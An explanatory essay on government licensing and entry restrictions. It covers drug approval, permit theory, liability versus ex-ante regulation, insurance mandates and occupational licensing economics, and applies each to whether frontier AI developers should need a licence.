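# Licensing and entry restrictions: why governments require permission to operate, and whether AI developers should need it

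## What is a licence, and what else can a government require of a firm?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. In most trades a firm may start when it likes, and officials intervene only if something goes wrong. But nobody may sell a new medicine, fly paying passengers, run a nuclear reactor or take deposits from the public until a regulator has agreed. Legislators, researchers and AI companies now argue over whether developers of the most capable AI systems should also need a licence. They use the word "licensing" for quite different rules, some much milder than a licence and one or two harsher.

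### A ban, proof, and the power to take permission back

A licence combines a general ban with permission that an applicant must earn with evidence, as in American drug law. Under the U.S. Code's section on *New drugs*, no person may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. To get approval, the applicant files full reports of the studies into whether the drug is safe and effective, along with its composition, the methods and facilities of manufacture, and the proposed label. The government then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing.

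The last part is a set of conditions, backed by the power to withdraw permission. USV Pharmaceutical already held approvals for products containing a citrus bioflavonoid when Congress amended the drug law in 1962. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later reviewed those approvals, the company submitted no "adequate and well controlled investigations" to support its claims of effectiveness, and the agency's commissioner withdrew the approvals, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1973 opinion on the case.

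*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014), by two American law professors, studies this power at length, using "permit" to mean what this account calls a licence. The condensed version, Biber and Ruhl (2016), breaks a permit into six elements: a statute confers the power, an administrative agency holds it, the agency has discretion, courts can review the decision, the agency grants permission affirmatively, and the act would otherwise be unlawful. Anything with all six is a permit, whatever its name. A scheme that lacks only the discretion is closer to a register. Without the statute and the courts, an official may still be able to stop a product by pressuring its maker, but the maker has no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to.

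Much of a licence's force comes from placing the burden of proof on the applicant. USLegal's reference page *licensing by administrative agencies* gives the general American rule that applicants must prove their eligibility to the agency's satisfaction. Congress put this burden on drug makers in 1938, after more than 100 patients had died from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Makers had never before had to provide evidence of safety in order to sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*.

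A pill sold as a dietary supplement faces the reverse rule. Under the U.S. Code, the government must prove each element of its case to have a supplement removed as unsafe, and the court decides the matter afresh. The FDA began to receive reports of harm from supplements containing ephedrine alkaloids, a group of stimulants, in the early 1990s but did not publish its rule against them until February 2004, according to a court ruling on CaseMine. They stayed on sale for about a decade despite doubts about their safety that would have kept a new drug off the market.

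The drug rule also keeps useful medicines from patients while their makers assemble evidence, so it is not better in general. Moving the burden of proof changes which mistakes a country makes more often. The public does not always know which rule applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* notes that in a 2014 FDA survey, more than half of the people who used vitamin and mineral supplements reported thinking that the government approves these products before sale.

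The same reversal occurs in land law. Under the ordinary law of nuisance, a neighbour who wants a court to stop a landowner's project must prove, at her own expense, that she has a right to stop it. *Environmental Permits*, an article hostile to American wetlands and species rules, objects that a permit regime shifts this burden to the landowner, who must in effect bargain with regulators to regain the right to build.

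### From a label to a ban

A licence is one of the stricter requirements a government can place on a firm. Disclosure is among the mildest, since the firm may do as it likes provided it tells buyers certain facts. The U.S. Code's provisions on *Misbranded food* require the label of a drink presented as containing fruit juice to show the percentage of juice.

Registration requires a firm to notify an authority, which cannot refuse on the merits. Any facility that makes, processes, packs or holds food for the American market must register. Officials mostly use a register to know whom to look for. The economist Milton Friedman, who distinguishes registration from certification and licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), gives the example of taxi drivers. If every cab displays a number, a passenger robbed by the driver at night need only remember it to identify the driver.

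Certification is an official or private statement that a person, firm or product meets a standard, but those without certification may still trade. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could call themselves certified public accountants. Private bodies also certify goods, and Friedman mentions the Good Housekeeping seal and industrial testing laboratories.

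Standards enforced by inspection go further, because they bind everyone in the trade. The government writes the rules, firms can start operating without permission, and inspectors check them afterwards. Supplement makers in the United States work under manufacturing rules of this kind. A product made in violation of those rules is unlawful even if nobody can show that it hurt anyone.

A licence is the next strictest requirement. A physician, for example, must satisfy an authority before treating patients, and risks a fine or jail for practising without its permission. An entry cap is stricter still because it limits how many firms may operate, even if more would qualify. New York City has long capped its yellow cabs by limiting the number of medallions, so an owner with a sound car and a clean record still cannot add a cab without one. A ban is the strictest, since no evidence earns permission.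 The 2004 rule on ephedrine supplements was a ban in practice because, according to an appeals court opinion on Justia, its effect was to prohibit their distribution.

Real rules often fall between these steps, and their official names are a poor guide to where they belong. The U.S. Code (2020), in its law of administrative procedure, defines "license" to include certificates, registrations, memberships and even statutory exemptions. A duty to notify can also come close to a licence. A firm that wants to sell a supplement with a new ingredient must notify the FDA at least 75 days beforehand and provide a history of use or other evidence that the ingredient should be safe. If the FDA finds the evidence insufficient, the product counts as adulterated, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements* (2017). The firm may go ahead without approval if the agency does not respond, but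 it must provide the evidence before selling the product. Such rules are better classified by whether the authority can refuse on the merits and whether the firm may proceed if the authority does not respond than by their names.

Friedman argued that people in a trade press for registration to become certification, and for certification to become licensing, because a licence keeps competitors out. Accountancy was already moving from certification towards licensing, as states reserved a growing range of work for certified accountants.

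### The person, the firm or the product

A government can license a person (a physician), a firm (a bank), a site (the location of a planned reactor), a product (a drug) or a single activity (filling in a particular wetland). For AI, the most important choice is between licensing the firm and licensing the product. An entity licence permits a firm to operate based on its competence, finances and conduct, while product approval permits a single product or model based on evidence about it.

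With entity licences, the regulator makes decisions rarely and relies on the firm to judge each new product. Withdrawing a licence shuts the whole business, so a regulator may hesitate to do it. Product approval requires a new decision for each product, and a refusal blocks only that product. It also needs a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one. Under American drug law, for example, an applicant relying on studies someone else carried out may amend the application to cover a different strength of the drug, but not a different drug. A developer that retrains parts of a model every few weeks would constantly raise the question of whether the changed model is a new product.

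The two forms can overlap. A drug application must describe the factory and its controls as well as the drug, so reviewers learn a good deal about the firm while judging the product.

### General and case-by-case permits

Licences also differ in how closely regulators examine the applicant. About twenty years before Biber and Ruhl wrote, the legal scholar Richard Epstein condemned the permit power as "a complete inversion" of how a legal system should distribute power, and called its operation a "racket". Biber and Ruhl concede that the power is vast and open to abuse, but they argue that Epstein attacked a caricature and that a lighter form of permit answers many of his complaints.

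The two professors call the heavy form a specific permit. The activity is unlawful until the agency has reviewed the individual case and approved it. *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, their essay for general readers in The Regulatory Review, gives the Keystone XL oil pipeline as an example. In this kind of process, applicants submit thousands of pages and officials take months to review them. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may proceed unless the agency steps in. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has issued general permits that let people fill wetlands in certain circumstances without filing any paperwork.

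General and specific permits both require work, but at different times. For a general permit, the agency studies the category once, with public comment and often an environmental review, and has little to do afterwards. Specific permits take little work to set up but a lot to run. They also burden small firms most, Biber and Ruhl point out, because much of the cost of an application is fixed, and a firm that has been through the process once finds renewal easier than a newcomer finds a first attempt. If a general permit does not require firms to notify the agency, the agency does not know who is doing what and cannot easily find violators. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), two of whom are environmental lawyers, accept the theory but reply that agencies such as the Army Corps often abuse general permits in practice.

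Biber and Ruhl choose between general and specific permits by how much harm the activity risks and how much that harm varies from case to case. They recommend a general permit when both are low, a specific permit when both are high, and something in between when one is high and the other low. They allow exceptions, for instance where a specific permit would shut out small businesses, but warn against making one for a single reason, especially political resistance. In 2015 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted a similar list of factors and added the agency's own resources. In-between forms already exist. For some wetland projects under a general permit, for example, the builder must still send in detailed plans and may have to wait for the Corps to authorise the work.

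A permit system can also fail because it covers too many people. The Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than a set quantity of a pollutant, often 100 tons a year. For pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, that meant thousands of large plants such as refineries, but the Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that it might mean six million sources for greenhouse gases. The agency tried to require permits from only the largest of these at first, and industry sued. According to Biber and Ruhl, the lawsuit was partly a gamble that the system would break down if it had to cover everyone. Many AI proposals use a similar cut-off called a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies.

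### Why go as far as a licence?

Governments have given several reasons for requiring a licence. The activity may endanger people who are not involved in it, as when an incompetent physician sets off an epidemic (Friedman's example, and the argument for licensing he took most seriously). Buyers may be unable to judge quality, since choosing a physician well almost requires a physician's knowledge. Officials may want to control the structure of a market because they believe too many competitors would ruin a service. Other reasons include the scarcity of radio frequencies and national security. Each reason implies a different kind of licence. A government worried about danger sets tests and conditions on conduct, one worried about quality examines applicants' competence, and one that wants to manage the market caps the number of licences, so that even a well-qualified applicant can be refused.

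### Where a licence could attach to an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The developer first runs an enormous body of text, code and images through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. Staff then test the model, and they often use it inside the company, for example to write software, before any customer sees it. To release the model, the developer can either keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights. Anyone can download and run a published model, known as an open-weight model,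 and nobody can recall it.

A licence could be required at any of these points, and the choice of point limits what kind of licence it can be. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator could examine only the firm, its plans and its security, which amounts to an entity licence. Once training ends, there is evidence about the model itself, and product approval becomes possible. If the ban covered only sale, as the drug law's ban covers entry into commerce, it would not cover the developer's in-house use of the model. Frontier developers are few, and their models differ a good deal from one another. If the potential harm is also as large as some researchers fear, which others dispute, Biber and Ruhl's rule would favour case-by-case permits for these developers and general permits or none for everyone else.

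The form of release matters as much. A developer that sells access can change the model's safeguards or switch it off, so a regulator could effectively impose conditions and later withdraw permission. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the regulator would have to get the decision right the first time, because an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies already on other people's machines.

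## When does danger justify permission in advance?

Many activities harm people who have no part in them. A factory's smoke drifts over households that neither own the factory nor buy from it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and a firm that does not pay for it has too little reason to reduce it. The ordinary legal remedy is liability. Victims sue after the harm, and the prospect of paying them makes the firm careful. If courts always made firms pay for all the harm they caused, a firm would take every precaution that cost less than the expected harm it prevented, and danger to others would be no reason to require permission. The argument for a licence therefore has to begin with the cases where lawsuits do not make firms pay in full.

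### Four tests and a worked example

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. One is knowledge. If firms understand a risk better than officials do, liability lets the firms choose their own precautions, while a regulator is likely to ask too much of some firms and too little of others. Another is whether the firm could pay for the harm in full. A firm that could not is "judgment-proof", and the part of the harm it cannot pay for does not deter it. A third is whether the firm would be sued at all, since victims may be unable to tell who harmed them or may each have lost too little to bother.

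The last consideration is administrative cost. A regulator must be paid every year, while courts are needed only when something goes wrong. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) compares a homeowner who cuts down a tree with a firm that pollutes the air. The threat of a neighbour's lawsuit controls the homeowner more cheaply than requiring permits would. For air pollution, writing good rules is cheaper than having everyone who breathes the smoke go to court.

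Shavell concludes that existing law follows these considerations fairly well. Lawmakers leave typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

Liability can fail badly when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would do $1,000bn of harm to outsiders. Its probability is 1%, and the firm can reduce that to 0.1% by spending $2bn. This would cut society's expected loss from $10bn to $1bn, saving $9bn. But the firm has assets of only $50bn, and no court can collect more than that. The precaution would cut the firm's own expected loss from $0.5bn to $0.05bn, saving it only $0.45bn, so a firm that considers only its own money will not spend the $2bn.

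This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its precautions were less than the court considers reasonable, so a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the accident happened. This raises its saving to $0.5bn, which is still only a quarter of the cost.

A larger harm would not give the firm more reason to take the precaution, because it can lose no more than its $50bn. At $10,000bn of harm, the precaution would be worth $90bn to society but still only $0.45bn to the firm. Under strict liability, the firm would need about $222bn to lose before the precaution paid for itself. If victims would sue successfully only half the time, the firm's saving would also fall by half. A court could in principle double the damages to make up for the missing suits, but the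 firm already could not pay for the full harm.

### Why not rules with fines?

The example shows that liability can fail, but not that anyone needs a licence. People who argue for licensing often infer the second from the first. Instead of requiring licences, a legislature could order every firm to take the $2bn precaution, send inspectors, and fine firms that had not taken it.

Such a fine works better than damages because the firm owes it for skipping the precaution, whether or not an accident follows. The firm complies if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than $2bn. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine just above $4bn is enough, and a firm with $50bn can pay it. The limit on the firm's assets matters only if inspectors catch fewer than one breach in 25, because then even a $50bn fine would not make it comply.

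Danger therefore justifies a licence only under further conditions. One is that breaches are hard to detect afterwards. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pressure vessel's walls years after construction, but may find no sign that a firm skipped a test or had weak security for a month. A licence applicant has to produce the evidence before starting, so the regulator does not have to detect breaches later.

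How fast harm spreads and whether it can be reversed also matter. Inspection works if officials can find a fault and order a repair before the fault does much damage, or if a repair can still stop the damage. Neither condition holds for something that spreads in hours or that nobody can recall.

The threat of losing a licence can also deter a firm more than a fine would. A young company may own little that a court could seize and still expect large profits for years. A fine can take only what the company has or can borrow, but withdrawing its licence also takes away its future business. The threat is weaker if the firm expects the regulator to hesitate. A regulator can get some of this leverage without a licensing system if the law lets it order a dangerous activity to stop. But if the regulator is slow or unsure, the activity continues in the meantime, whereas a licensing system would hold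 it back until the regulator approved it.

In the example, the precaution leaves society $7bn better off after its cost. If licensing delayed a product long enough for the public to lose more than $7bn in benefits, the country would have done better to accept the risk. The calculation also holds only if the regulator knows which precaution to require.

### Lawsuits and rules together

A country that requires a licence can also allow lawsuits. Patients, for example, can still sue the maker of an approved drug. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators do not know enough about the risk and liability does not sufficiently deter firms that might escape suit or be unable to pay. As Kolstad and his co-authors summarise the model, a single standard for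 all firms makes those that could do only modest harm careful enough, while the threat of lawsuits pushes firms that could do great harm to take more care than the standard requires.

The published version of the 1987 paper, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, the firm can pay and victims will sue, but the firm does not know how much precaution a court will demand. If x is the firm's level of precaution, C(x) the cost of that precaution and A(x) the expected cost of accidents, the socially best x minimises C(x) + A(x). Under a negligence rule, the firm instead minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x), where R(x) is the probability that a court will find x too low.

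Extra precaution makes a finding of negligence less likely and reduces the accident costs a firm might have to pay, though the firm discounts that reduction by the chance that it would escape liability anyway. Firms take too much care when the legal standard is fairly clear, because a little more care then greatly improves their chances in court. They take too little when the standard is very uncertain, because a little more care barely changes those chances. They also take too little if extra precaution is very expensive or if they expect courts to be lenient.

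In this model, a minimum safety standard always raises precaution, so it helps only where firms would otherwise be too careless. More surprisingly, the model implies that lawmakers should then set the minimum below the level of care they want. Firms will take more care than the minimum requires because a court may demand more, so a standard set at the ideal level would lead them to take too much. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, add a mild assumption that completes the argument.

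For licensing, this suggests that the conditions of a licence should be a minimum, with courts free to demand more. This holds only to the extent that lawsuits work. Where a suit has no chance of succeeding, the authors want regulation alone, set at the full ideal level. They think this might happen, for example, when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but people suspect they would be catastrophic. Writing in 1987, they gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology with an uncertain legal standard.

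### Frontier AI under Shavell's tests

Knowledge counts against regulating frontier AI, because developers know their models before anyone outside does. An official who prescribes particular precautions may choose the wrong ones, or ones that the next model makes pointless. A licence reduces this disadvantage by making the applicant hand over evidence, although a law that merely required disclosure would produce much of the same evidence with less delay. (Whether even the developers can measure the risk is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

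A firm that knows more will not necessarily act on what it knows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists reasons why AI developers may spend too little on safety even if they can pay for the harm they cause. They are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive upfront, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. A young industry full of start-ups also attracts overconfident founders. Trout works for an insurer of AI risks and has an interest in finding such problems, but most of them are familiar from other industries.

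Developers vary greatly in their ability to pay. Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. In the example, a firm with $300bn to lose would take the $2bn precaution without any regulator, because doing so would save it $2.7bn. It would refuse a precaution costing $5bn, even though the benefit to society would exceed that cost too. So even the largest companies are judgment-proof against a catastrophe on this scale, but the gap is much smaller for them than for a firm with $50bn.

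Trout counted Anthropic among the smaller private start-ups, whose assets are mostly ideas and staff, but by October 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams. An accident large enough to bring claims in the hundreds of billions would also destroy much of the share price, and the staff could leave, so the valuation does not show how much victims could collect. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it under terms it could not cancel, so suppliers would have claims alongside those of the victims.

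The chance of a lawsuit depends on the harm. A business whose AI agent makes a bad trade or writes faulty code knows what happened and whom to blame. An attack is much harder to trace if the attacker used several models, including an open-weight model that strangers had modified. Trout doubts that developers would be liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because nobody could attribute the cause to one of them. Courts commonly require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so a developer with a 30% chance of having caused it may pay nothing.

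Administrative cost favours regulation for frontier developers and liability for everyone else. Regulating the few frontier developers would cost little compared with losses of the size in the example. Requiring permission from every business that adapts or uses a model would be like requiring a permit to fell a tree, with administrative costs out of proportion to the harm prevented. The case for permission in advance is therefore fairly narrow, covering catastrophic harm to outsiders from a few developers, and it is weakened by how little officials know about the technology. Lawsuits look adequate for ordinary errors and disputes.

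### Sachs and Karp on which should come first

The economist Jeffrey Sachs goes further, arguing in Common Dreams in October 2026 that catastrophic or existential harms can only be controlled beforehand, through licences, independent tests and a legal power to halt. He starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. He argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that someone will insure, regulate or otherwise compensate the harm a company does to others. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on the company being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and he argues that nobody could pay for harm on this scale. Sachs adds that Anthropic reportedly warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, which Reuters had reviewed.

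Sachs wants Congress to require frontier developers to hold a federal licence before they can sell shares to the public. The licence would require developers to undergo independent evaluation before deployment, maintain insurance and compensation funds scaled to the plausible harm, and accept an authority that could pause training. Companies already on the stock market would also need the licence.

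The argument about payment is sound but limited. It depends little on limited liability, since shareholders with unlimited liability could not repay an existential harm either. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a related but more modest point about deaths and serious injuries, which money never fully compensates. It finds that negligence suits alone are inefficient for such harms and that the best policy may combine suits with regulation.

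Sachs's argument is weaker on why control beforehand must take the form of a licence. Binding rules and a power to halt would also apply before any harm occurred, and he does not explain why they would fail. Tying the licence to the stock market is even odder, because the danger comes from training and releasing models. Under the statute he describes, a developer with enough private money could apparently avoid the requirement by staying off the stock market.

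In a CNBC interview reported in Financial Express' *Palantir CEO joins Altman, Musk in demanding AI guardrails*, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, supported "reasonable guidelines" so long as someone enforces them. He put civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives ahead of new regulatory bodies or an industry-wide slowdown.

Criminal liability partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's ability to pay. An executive who fears prison may well spend $2bn of the shareholders' money to avoid it. Sachs also wants executives to be personally liable. But a prosecutor has to prove a particular person's guilt, which is difficult when hundreds of people worked on a model. The law must also specify a precaution before anyone can be punished for omitting it, so criminal liability requires the safety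 standards that Karp would prefer to keep secondary.

Karp's own example involves the kind of harm that courts handle best. Some Palantir customers allegedly found that competitors had gained access to their proprietary information after AI companies trained on it. Those customers know what they lost, suspect who is responsible and can afford lawyers. People hurt in an AI-assisted attack on a water supply might have none of these advantages. Karp also predicted that AI companies facing so many claims would seek protection from the federal government, the only institution able to provide it, and that this could end in nationalisation. He did not recommend this. If he is right, heavy liability may not last, because the firms it threatens most will lobby for protection.

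### Can compulsory insurance replace a licence?

A government that worries about unpaid claims can require firms to hold enough assets or insurance to meet them. Shavell notes in a later article that such requirements exist in driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. When insurance is compulsory, insurers can also do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect the firm, charge more for bad practice and refuse cover to the worst applicants. A firm refused cover cannot legally operate, much as if a regulator had turned it down, but the decision is made by a private company with its own money at stake.

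Insurance also makes a firm less careful, since the insurer will pay for its losses. Whether the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect varies by industry. Trout cites insurers who paid for safety research and enforced safety codes, but also insurers who underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to meet formal requirements rather than reduce risk.

The greater difficulty for frontier AI is that companies cannot buy enough cover. Trout estimates that the most any company can buy commercially, across several policies, is about $20bn. In the example, if the firm had $20bn of accurately priced cover, taking the precaution would reduce its premium by $0.18bn. Including the $0.45bn it saves on its own assets, the firm would gain $0.63bn, still far below $2bn. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of only about $1,100bn, so one accident of $1,000bn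 would use up nearly all of it. Existing policies also exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes people fear most from AI.

Trout concludes that the market will not provide the right cover on its own. He proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably met through a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Developers could not meet the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk, but hopes that measures against lesser catastrophes would also reduce existential risk.

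Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, every other reactor operator must contribute to a shared second layer, which gives each of them a reason to care how the others run their plants. Liability is capped at the total of the two layers, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do if damages exceed it. The Act makes claims easier to pay, but the cap leaves the public with the risk of the worst accidents.

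In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes something similar for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophic events, nobody else would be liable for them, and the law would cap the amount and require insurance. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above what the developer could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, is an improvement. That works for a small developer, but for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, a cap that high would far exceed the $20bn that insurers can provide. If lawmakers lowered the cap to $20bn to make it insurable, the company would have less to lose than under ordinary liability, and so less reason to be careful.

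Congress required a federal licence when it opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954, three years before the Price-Anderson Act. Insurance did not replace the licence, and reactor operators still need both.

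## Does licensing protect buyers who cannot judge quality?

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that about one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds an occupational licence. Danger to outsiders does not explain all of these licences. Nearly every state licenses barbers, for example, though a bad barber rarely harms anyone except the customer. The other common defence of licensing is that customers cannot tell good work from bad. Economists call this problem information asymmetry, because the seller knows more than the buyer about what is for sale.

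### Why patients cannot shop around

A buyer who can judge what a product will do for him loses little by knowing less than the seller about how it is made. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that medicine is different because the patient knows far less than the physician about what the treatment will do. He cannot test a treatment before having it. Buyers of most goods can learn from their own or other people's experience because they have "an adequate number of trials", but few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn who treats it well. The outcome is also a poor guide, since some patients get worse under excellent care.

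Arrow reasoned that with ideal insurance, patients would in effect pay only for results, so the physician's greater knowledge would not matter to them. Such insurance hardly exists, partly because an insurer cannot easily tell an avoidable failure from an unavoidable one. Patients therefore rely on trust, which codes of conduct and strict entry requirements support. Arrow thought this explained medical licensing better than the idea that physicians were a monopoly trying to raise their income. He granted that physicians gain from fewer competitors, but thought the public pressure for licensing must have deeper causes.

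Arrow also saw that licensing narrows the range of quality on offer and reserves for physicians simple tasks that people with less training could do more cheaply. A licence shows only that a physician was once trained, and some fall behind as medicine changes. Arrow described three options for any occupation: license it, certify its members, or leave buyers to choose for themselves. The choice depends on how hard buyers find it to choose unaided and how much a mistake would harm them.

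### How a market can collapse

Bad sellers can also drive out good ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

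Suppose 100 sellers offer a service, and their quality q runs evenly from 0 to 100. A seller of quality q will not accept less than q dollars, and buyers value the service at 1.5q dollars, so every possible sale would benefit both sides. There are more buyers than sellers. If buyers could see quality, all 100 sellers would trade, and the total gain would be about $2,500.

But buyers know only the average quality. At $100, every seller is willing to sell, but the average quality is 50, which is worth $75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At $75, the best quarter of sellers drop out, the average falls to 37.5, and the service is worth only about $56. At any price p, only sellers with q below p remain. Their average quality is p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. This is less than p, so nobody trades. Akerlof's own example uses the same ratio of 1.5 and has the same result.

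Few real markets disappear completely. Akerlof pointed to health insurance for older Americans, where buyers know more about their own health than insurers do. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. He argued that insurers could not solve the problem by raising premiums, because the healthiest customers would leave first. The figures fit his theory but don't prove it, because older people also had less money.

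A minimum standard can restore the market. Suppose the law bans sellers of quality below L. At price p, the remaining sellers have qualities between L and p, and buyers value their average at 0.75(L + p), so buyers will pay p as long as it is at most 3L. The best seller will not join for less than $100, so bringing that seller in requires L to be at least 33.3. The table shows the result for several standards, assuming buyers bid the price up to what the average service is worth to them.

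| Minimum standard | Sellers who trade | Price | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | $0 |
| 20 | Quality 20 to 60 | $60 | About $800 |
| 34 | Quality 34 to 100 | About $100 | About $2,200 |
| 60 | Quality 60 to 100 | $120 | About $1,600 |

A standard of 34 restores trade among everyone who qualifies. Sellers below it lose nothing, because they could not sell before either. A standard of 60 also allows trade, but it excludes sellers with qualities from 34 to 60, whose work buyers would have valued at more than it cost. Excluding them loses more than a quarter of the gain from trade that a standard of 34 would produce.

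Hayne Leland set out the general theory in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), showing that quality tends to deteriorate in such markets. He found that a minimum standard improves matters in some cases, though it does not generally produce the best possible result. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is widespread but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. Some of Leland's conclusions fail if suppliers' opportunity costs, meaning what they give up by staying in the trade, are decreasing. In the example above, the best sellers leave first because they have the best alternatives. Metzger concluded that the lemons problem does not by itself justify a licence.

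### Who sets the standard

Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. One reason is that the sellers who still qualify can charge more. In the example, raising the standard from 34 to 60 raises the price from about $100 to $120, because buyers expect better work. Each seller above the new line earns nearly $20 more per sale for the same work. If the 66 licensed sellers voted, a majority would gain from any standard up to about 67. The remaining 33 or so could then vote again and raise it to 83. In this example the excluded sellers bear the whole loss, since buyers were already paying all that the service was worth to them. Real buyers differ, and some would rather have a cheaper service of lower quality than none.

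The people who vote may sincerely believe they are protecting the public. Friedman describes a lawyers' meeting where a colleague mocked strict admission standards by comparing them to a rule against making any car worse than a Cadillac. A man in the audience approved of the comparison and said the country could afford only Cadillac lawyers.

Professions often set their own licensing standards. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found in the 1950s that 75% of American licensing boards consisted entirely of people licensed in the occupation they governed. Gellhorn also found that in 1929, none of 18 representative states required barbers to have graduated from a barber college. By the time he wrote, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of barber college instruction, followed by an apprenticeship, although barbering had presumably not become much more dangerous.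 The problem seems to have lasted. Professor Rebecca Allensworth, who discussed her recent book on licensing with the Hoover Institution, considers the American system especially prone to conflicts of interest.

### Would a certificate be enough?

Friedman argued that buyers who cannot judge quality need information, which a certificate can provide without banning anyone. In his view, a buyer who knowingly hires an uncertified practitioner has no complaint. He applied this even to medicine, which he chose because it offered the strongest case for licensing. Arrow wrote a year later that nobody seemed to have seriously discussed certifying physicians instead of licensing them.

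In the example, a certificate does everything a licence does. If an honest certifier marks every seller of quality 34 or more, certified sellers trade at about $100. Uncertified sellers still cannot trade, but a second grade for qualities from 12 to 34 would let most of them do so. Their average quality would be 23, worth $34.50 to a buyer, which is enough to attract even the best of them. A licence with a single standard could not add this second group of sellers. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, even Leland conceded that certification would probably do better than a licence.

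Certification also limits the damage when a profession sets the bar too high. Friedman argued that if certified practitioners become too expensive, the public will turn to uncertified ones. But if buyers know only the average quality of uncertified sellers, that part of the market may already have collapsed. A rival certifier would solve this problem. If the profession's certificate started at 60, another body could certify sellers from 20 to 60, whose average service would be worth $60. A licence set at 60 would make it illegal for those sellers to operate.

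Private certifiers may provide too little information about quality. Friedman acknowledged that they cannot easily stop buyers from passing on the information they purchase, so they may be unable to charge for all the value they create. He accepted this as a possible reason for the government to certify. Many sellers pay for certification instead, but then the certifier relies on the people it judges for income.

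The economist Carl Shapiro raises a stronger objection to certification. In the lemons example each seller's quality is fixed, but a real practitioner can choose how much to train and how carefully to work. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro 1986) treats a licence as a minimum amount of training. More training reduces the temptation to skimp on work the customer cannot check. Compulsory training may do more good than harm overall if customers cannot observe how much training a practitioner has had. If they can, a licence leaves some people worse off and nobody better off.

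Certification lets customers see practitioners' training, so to stand out, practitioners may train for longer than the work requires. In Shapiro's model, this waste can be so large that everyone would be better off with licensing or with no rule at all. Both licensing and certification tend to help customers who care a lot about quality and hurt those who do not.

Certification cannot protect people who are not party to the sale. In Friedman's epidemic example, a patient may knowingly hire an uncertified physician to save money, but the neighbours who catch the disease have no say in that choice. Giving the patient more accurate information does not help the neighbours, because the patient has little reason to act on their behalf. Similarly, a homeowner who hires a cheap electrician and later sells the house passes the risk to the buyer.

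### What licensing has done for buyers

Kleiner and Soltas tested the effects of licensing by comparing American states that license the same occupation differently. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. They used a government survey of more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018 to measure the share of workers with a licence in each occupation and state. They then compared that share with wages, hours and employment, after allowing for general differences between states and between occupations.

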